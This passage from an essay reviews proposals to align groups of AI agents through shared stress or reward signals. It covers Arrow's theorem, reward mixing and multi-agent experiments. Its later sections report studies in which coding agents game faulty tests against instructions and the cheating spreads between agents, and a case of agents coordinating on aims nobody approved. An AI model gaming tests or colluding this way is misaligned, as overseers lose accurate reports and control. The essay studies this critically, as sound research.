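*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* calls this process "the only way alignment can occur" in decentralized systems whose parts do not represent the overall goal. The reasoning is that parts cannot systematically correct the group's errors without information about them. This is plausible, but the conclusion follows largely from the paper's definition of a virtual governor, which includes any feedback that turns group errors into individual responses. The paper also applies the term to the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere and to abstract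 structures in mathematics, neither of which involves members exchanging stress signals. The claim excludes groups whose members know the shared goal, although people and AIs can discuss a goal, write it down and agree to follow it.

The paper also links its claim to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that such a rule must have a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* describes the governor as a distributed, "emergent" dictator, but Arrow's dictator is a single voter whose strict preferences win whatever the others want.

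A voting rule can produce a consistent group ranking without a dictator if it gives up one of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority voting produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each voter instead gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, all three options tie on three points, which is a consistent ranking that matches none of the voters' own. This rule gives up the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. The paper calls Arrow's theorem "congruent" with its framework rather than a proof of it, so the framework could hold without the theorem. Taken literally, though, the comparison would describe one member ruling the rest, which alignment researchers want to prevent.

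Members can also leave the group. The paper treats cancer as cells abandoning one governor for another, and describes flatworms in which two governors seem to compete. After a drug disturbs their electrical signals, some worms regrow one head, but if researchers cut them again, they may regrow either one or two. Leaving is a serious problem for AI alignment because the most capable AI may need the group least. People also cannot simply forbid dissent because, as the paper argues, prices stay informative only while participants are free to disagree with them.

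The most important concession in *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, made near the end, is that the governor's goals may match those of no human or organization. The paper also suggests that virtual governors will solve the alignment problem "in one sense or another", but only in the sense that the members will coordinate around something. People could steer the governor with taxes, subsidies and prediction markets, as they already do in the economy, but they would have to decide where to steer it. The paper leaves the question of how to predict a governor's goals to future research.

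### When the members have no policy in common

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) makes the related argument that too much control from above breaks a group apart. Lyons and colleagues cite this work and thank Bennett for comments on theirs, so the two arguments are not wholly independent.

Bennett represents each member by the set of policies it can follow while still doing its own task. The group can act as one only if at least one policy belongs to every set. Suppose three members can follow {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, so that all three share c. If a rule from above forbids the first member from following c, no policy suits all three, though the first two still share b and the last two share c and d. Each member can keep working, but only alone or in a smaller group. Bennett calls this breakdown "cancer-like", purely as an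 analogy.

Bennett also proves a limit on systems built in layers, such as cells, organs and bodies. Let w be the number of ways a lower layer's policy leaves its behaviour open, U the adaptability of the layer above, and C the number of outputs that count as correct in that higher layer. Then U + C ≤ 2^w. If tighter constraints reduce w from 4 to 3, the limit on U + C falls from 16 to 8. The practical advice is to use the weakest constraints that still achieve the purpose and delegate the rest to the lower layer.

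The theorem limits how well a system can adapt, but it doesn't guarantee that a freer system will adapt better. It also doesn't measure safety. Rules for AI often exist to remove harmful options, and a policy that every member can follow may still hurt outsiders. The comparison with cells fits groups of AI agents better than today's ordinary computers, which are hardly at risk of splintering. Bennett notes that a graphics chip removed from a system does not go on pursuing goals, and *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about machines whose parts have no goals of their own.

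Bennett's model also counts against the claim that values don't matter. Whether the members have a policy in common depends on which policies each of them can accept. If no policy is acceptable to all of them, sharing signals will not help unless it changes what they can accept.

### Levin's doubts about choosing values

Levin's essay *Short thoughts on AI alignment* gives a separate reason for scepticism about giving AIs the right values. He argues that "human values" are too varied to serve as a target, since some cultures reject even individual agency and free thinking. He denies that this makes all values equal. "We are going to have to pick," he writes, and the choice has to be explicit. Levin also questions whether human flourishing is a clear enough goal, although he co-wrote *Positive Alignment: Artificial Intelligence for Human Flourishing* with Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026).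 The two positions are compatible if people can promote flourishing without agreeing on everything it involves.

Levin's essay is consistent with the April paper's doubts about a single list of human values, but it conflicts with the claim that alignment is mainly engineering. The central bank's futures market works only after someone has set the 5% target. An alignment compiler would also need targets, and the essay explains why people would disagree about them.

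Levin also argues that designers do not fully set a system's motives. In his view, even simple algorithms and artificially built organisms show goals and abilities that nobody put there. He suggests that such goals enter the physical world from a space of possible minds, an idea he acknowledges is highly controversial. The weaker claim, that designers cannot reliably predict a system's goals, does not depend on this idea.

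If designers cannot predict an AI's motives, a market has some appeal because it can respond to the AI's actions even when no one knows the reasons for them. But Levin also suggests that people may learn nothing from a language model's words about whatever mind it has. If the model's trades came from the same process as its words, the compiler could receive answers that look sincere but contain no information about the motives it was built to discover.

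## Evidence from AI agents that share rewards and signals

No published experiment appears to have tested Levin's whole mechanism in AI agents, and the alignment compiler also remains a proposal. A full test of the mechanism would have agents respond to one another's errors without knowing whose they are, and check whether the group takes on a larger goal as a result. The closest experiments give one simulated agent a share of another's hunger.

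### Sharing a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents to keep their own energy at a setpoint. In the simplest game, one agent controls the food, and at each step it either eats the food or gives it to a partner that cannot feed itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The game ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

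Each agent has a quantity called its drive, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Only the agent with the food learns, and it learns to reduce its own drive. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent. In the two coupled versions, half of the partner's drive counted towards the agent's own, so feeding a hungry partner lowered the agent's drive by about 1.5. In the two uncoupled versions, feeding the partner did not change the agent's drive. One agent in each pair could observe its partner's energy, and the other could not.

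The uncoupled agents rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner was hungry. Both coupled versions learned to keep the two agents fed. The coupled agent that could not see its partner's energy gave far more food than necessary, while the one that could see it gave food mainly when the partner needed it. Help was more efficient when the agent knew whose need it was, although Levin's account depends on erasing that information.

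Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the pattern in a small hand-written controller that does not learn. In one task, the helper had to carry food along a corridor to its partner. Coupling lowered the helper's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. The helper stopped helping when Sanyal gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. When living and moving used more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried saved the partner.

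Sanyal acknowledges that observation alone had to fail in this controller, because information about the partner could not otherwise affect the agent's choices. Observation alone was similarly bound to fail in the earlier experiment, because an agent trained only on its own energy gains nothing by giving food away. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin describes stress as spreading through "hard-to-ignore signals". Here, the researchers fixed the signal's weight themselves, so the agents could not ignore it.

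### Mixing rewards

Reward mixing is the general form of this coupling. It trains each artificial agent on a weighted sum of its own reward and the rewards of others. With two agents, agent i learns from

r′ᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + wrⱼ

where rᵢ is its own reward, rⱼ is the other's, and w is the weight on the other's. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents gave their own drive twice the weight of their partner's, which corresponds to w = 1/3.

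The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of mixing rewards. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| This player | Other player | Own reward | Other's reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5w |
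| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 5w |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without mixing, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. With mixing, cooperating with a cooperator is better when 3 > 5 − 5w, or w > 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is better when 5w > 1, or w > 0.2. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases when w is above 0.4. When w is between 0.2 and 0.4, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

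Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate how much of its own reward each player can keep in games of this kind while cooperation remains the best choice. In a two-player game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is three quarters. In a three-player version in which each player's cooperation helps only one of the others, the limit is three fifths if everyone shares equally with everyone, but three quarters if each player shares only with the one whose choice affects it. This gives some support to sharing stress locally, as cells do, because a cell's neighbours are the ones that can move out of its way.

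The same arithmetic describes a cartel. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two players are the only firms in a market. Cooperating means charging a high price, defecting means undercutting, and the payoffs are profits in millions of dollars. Customers lose $6 million when both firms charge the high price instead of the low one. Once w exceeds 0.4, each firm charges the high price whatever its rival does, and together they earn $4 million more than if both had undercut. Mixing their rewards has aligned the firms with each other, but neither firm's reward includes the customers' larger loss.

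### Groups of learning agents

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested reward mixing in three games that last thousands of steps. They first trained each agent only on its own reward, then made the agents share more and more of their rewards, repeating the process five times from different random starts.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as fewer remain and never return to a patch picked bare. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The group's average harvest was 208 apples when each agent kept 46% of its own reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. At 29%, an agent gives away most of its reward but still weights its own reward about 2.5 times as heavily as each other agent's.

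In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and cleaning earns nothing directly. The agents reached the best harvest only when they kept no more than about 25% of their own reward and shared the rest. In one recorded run, an agent only cleaned, and all its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. Sharing rewards had produced a division of labour, somewhat like the specialization of cells in a body.

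Sharing slightly lowered the total reward in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even without sharing, selfish agents did better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everyone. Willis and colleagues think sharing made this harder to learn. Sharing makes an agent's reward depend partly on what others do, which obscures the signal's origin, so the agent has more trouble telling which of its own actions raised its reward.

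These results are good evidence that mixing can make a group cooperate and that the right amount depends on the game. They cannot show whether mixing makes the group safe for others, because none of the three games includes an outsider the group could harm.

### Fault signals between language models

Teams of language-model agents usually run after training, so nobody mixes their rewards while they work, but they can still exchange signals. In *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) borrowed from the immune system to protect such teams from faulty members. Each agent checks its dealings with every other agent for signs of normal behaviour, unexpected trouble or known attacks. It turns these signs into trust scores, which it shares with randomly chosen teammates.

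The researchers gave each message a 20% chance of being corrupted and measured how the teams did on tasks such as writing code and translating. With GPT-4o, performance fell 4.8%, and the team recovered 93.4% of the loss. The best of four rival systems lost 21.6% and recovered 19.3% of that. In another test, with a malicious agent in the team, the full system identified it in 94% of runs, compared with 18% when the agents kept no trust scores.

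Some of the paper's figures look unreliable. In a cooking game, the paper compares ordinary teams with and without a faulty agent, across nine models and six levels of difficulty. Allowing for rounding, every non-zero score with the faulty agent is exactly 50%, 60%, 65% or 70% of the score without it. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the results need replication.

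Even if the results hold up, this system is close to the opposite of stress sharing. Its signals identify a suspect agent, which the others isolate instead of helping. Darabi and colleagues also leave to future work the case of teams in which several bad agents collude.

### When bad conduct spreads

Influence between agents can also make a team worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

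Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison does not prove contagion, because a problem that makes cheating more likely would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread,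 keeping cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated.

None of this tests shared stress, since the agents passed on code, labels and messages, and no agent's error became part of another's reward. The closest result is that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Seeing others fail led some agents to look for another way to pass, and the easiest way broke the rules. But the agents also learned from the failures that honest code would not pass, so the effect may have nothing to do with anything like stress.

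The experiments bear on the claim by Lyons and colleagues that alignment is a property of the whole system. An agent that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated alongside certain other agents, so testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

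In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a case in which many AI agents coordinated on aims that nobody had approved. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. This would have looked like an improvement if only the team's success had been measured.

### Organic alignment

Softmax, a start-up co-founded by Emmett Shear, wants AI agents to align as the cells of a body do. Its *Align to flourish* describes this "organic alignment", in which members of a group depend on one another and come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. The company plans to train small groups of agents in simple games, combine successful groups into larger agents, and repeat the process until the agents can align with humans in the same way.

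As of November 2026, Softmax had not reported results from this plan. Its list of its own writing, *Essays and research*, contained essays but no experimental reports. The closest thing to data is an informal comparison of language model answers in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026). The essay discusses a poll in which people who press red always survive, while those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. Language models leaned towards blue when they answered quickly and towards red when they reasoned at length. Agarwal says the answers change with small differences in wording and are not conclusive.

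The essay acknowledges the weakness of the analogy. It says that a world of cooperating AIs resembling bodies, packs and societies is "not necessarily a good thing", and lists cancer, slavery and factory farming among the things such groups have produced.

### An experiment that would test the transfer

A direct test would train the same agents with and without a shared error signal, and score them on both the group's success and the harm to outsiders. Researchers could adapt the game Clean Up for this. Each agent's error would be how far its energy fell below a setpoint. A second population would live downstream, unable to retaliate. The agents could clean the river slowly, or two of them could work together to flush the waste downstream quickly.

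| Version | Errors that count in an agent's reward | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Its own | Its own error |
| Labelled sharing | Its own and its neighbours' | Each error and its source |
| Anonymous sharing | Its own and its neighbours' | Only the total |
| Scrambled sharing | Its own and errors replayed from unrelated games | Only the total |
| Wider sharing | Its own, its neighbours' and the outsiders' | Only the total |

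The scrambled version would test whether any benefit comes from real information about the neighbours. Comparing the labelled and anonymous versions would show how much hiding the signal's source helps. If labelled sharing did just as well, anonymity would be useful only for stopping agents from discounting one another's errors, which designers can also do by fixing the weights.

Researchers could test for larger goals by damaging a distant stretch of the river and watching whether the agents repair it before any of them runs short of food. They would measure harm by tracking the energy of the population downstream. The cartel example suggests that agents sharing errors only among themselves would get better at flushing waste together, which would raise both the group's score and the harm. If the harm fell only when sharing extended to the downstream population, that population's safety would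 depend on the designers' decision to include it.
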